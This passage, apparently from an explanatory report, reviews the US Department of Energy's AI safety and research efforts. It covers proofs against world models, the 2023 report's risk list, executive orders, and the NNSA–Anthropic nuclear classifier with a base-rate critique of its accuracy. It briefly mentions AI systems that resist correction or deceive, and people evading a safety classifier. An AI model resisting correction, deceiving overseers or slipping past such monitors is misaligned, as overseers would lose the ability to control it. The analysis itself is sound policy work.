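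But the proof only covers the equation. If a heavy storm can add 3 centimetres in a minute, the filter will let the controller leave the level at 99, and the tank will overflow. Somebody still has to check the world model against the real world, a validation problem the laboratories have had since they stopped testing weapons. A proof shifts the burden of checking from the AI system to the world model. This is useful when the world model is a well-tested description of a tank or a cooling loop, and the department's laboratories are unusually good at producing such descriptions.

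This approach is much less useful for an AI research assistant that exchanges messages with people, because the world model would have to cover every safety-relevant effect on those people and the specification would have to define harm mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that harm is hard to formalise.

Two years later, world models that agents learn and verifiers can check were still a vision with some early results, according to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026). In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and warns that even accurate predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors in a system's observations, memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions and can persist as the system updates itself.

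### Ethics and risks to society in the 2023 report

The executive summary of the Department of Energy's 2023 report takes its list of dangers from an open letter by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. The letter mentions errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for "bad actors" and effects on jobs. None of these involves a system that pursues a mistaken goal or resists correction. The chapters on foundation models, mathematics and ethics don't discuss deception by models or loss of human control either.

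The contributors had come across at least some AI safety literature. Their chapter on foundation models cites an essay on the risks of emergent behaviour by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote both the 2016 and the 2021 safety agendas. The citation appears in a passage praising the models' "surprising emergent capabilities".

In the same chapter, the contributors promised "key controls" to ensure responsible use, limit risk and detect threats to security and accuracy. They then listed the research needed to build the first foundation models, which covered data, training methods, computing and facilities but not the controls. They did warn that models for security, biomedicine and healthcare could spread harm and pose a national threat, and concluded that government agencies should help build them.

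Ethics shares a chapter with the workforce, and most of the chapter is about recruitment, training and diversity. In discussions in late 2021 and early 2022, people across the department had identified a need for an advisory framework on ethical questions. The contributors thought the arrival of ChatGPT and its rivals made this more urgent. They also observed that public statements on AI ethics tend to list broad principles, with little on the tools for applying them. They wanted the department's framework to include guidance on applying its principles, but left others to write that guidance.

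### What the department did next

When the laboratories released the report, Rick Stevens of Argonne, who co-led the work, called the department "the natural leader for developing trustworthy, responsible AI", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave the department 270 days to plan tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threat. The order also called for guardrails to reduce those risks. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the requirement without forbidding the work.

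In the reports, the laboratories mainly asked whether a model's answers were accurate enough to use. In tests for misuse, such as asking a chatbot how to build a weapon, an accurate answer is more dangerous than an inaccurate one.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute set up a task force to test models for national security risks, and the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories joined. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

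NNSA also worked directly with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Private companies can't easily judge what nuclear information is dangerous, because much of it is secret. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. It was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests.

An operator can't tell from that figure how the classifier would perform on real traffic, where dangerous requests are presumably rare. Suppose that 100 in a million nuclear-related conversations are dangerous, and that the classifier is wrong about 4 per cent of each kind. It would catch 96 of the 100 but also flag almost 40,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flagged conversation in 420 would be dangerous. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99 per cent accurate on the same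 traffic. An operator needs separate rates for missed dangers and false alarms, and needs both for people who are trying to evade detection.

The department's larger programmes look more like the 2023 blueprint. In July 2024 it proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which would have combined scientific data, computing, trustworthy models and applications. A Senate bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, but Congress didn't pass it.

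President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order told the department to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific datasets, foundation models, AI agents and automated laboratories, and to demonstrate a first working version within 270 days. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investment in it.

These plans have much in common with the 2023 report, but that doesn't prove the report led to them. The same laboratories would do much of the work in both, and by 2024 governments and companies around the world wanted larger models and more computing. Testing for misuse has a weaker connection to the report, whose contributors wrote much more about building models than about keeping weapons knowledge out of them.

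The Genesis order requires the platform to meet standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. These standards help keep out intruders and protect secrets, but they don't establish when a scientist should believe a model's prediction or how much access an operator should give an agent that the department itself has let in.
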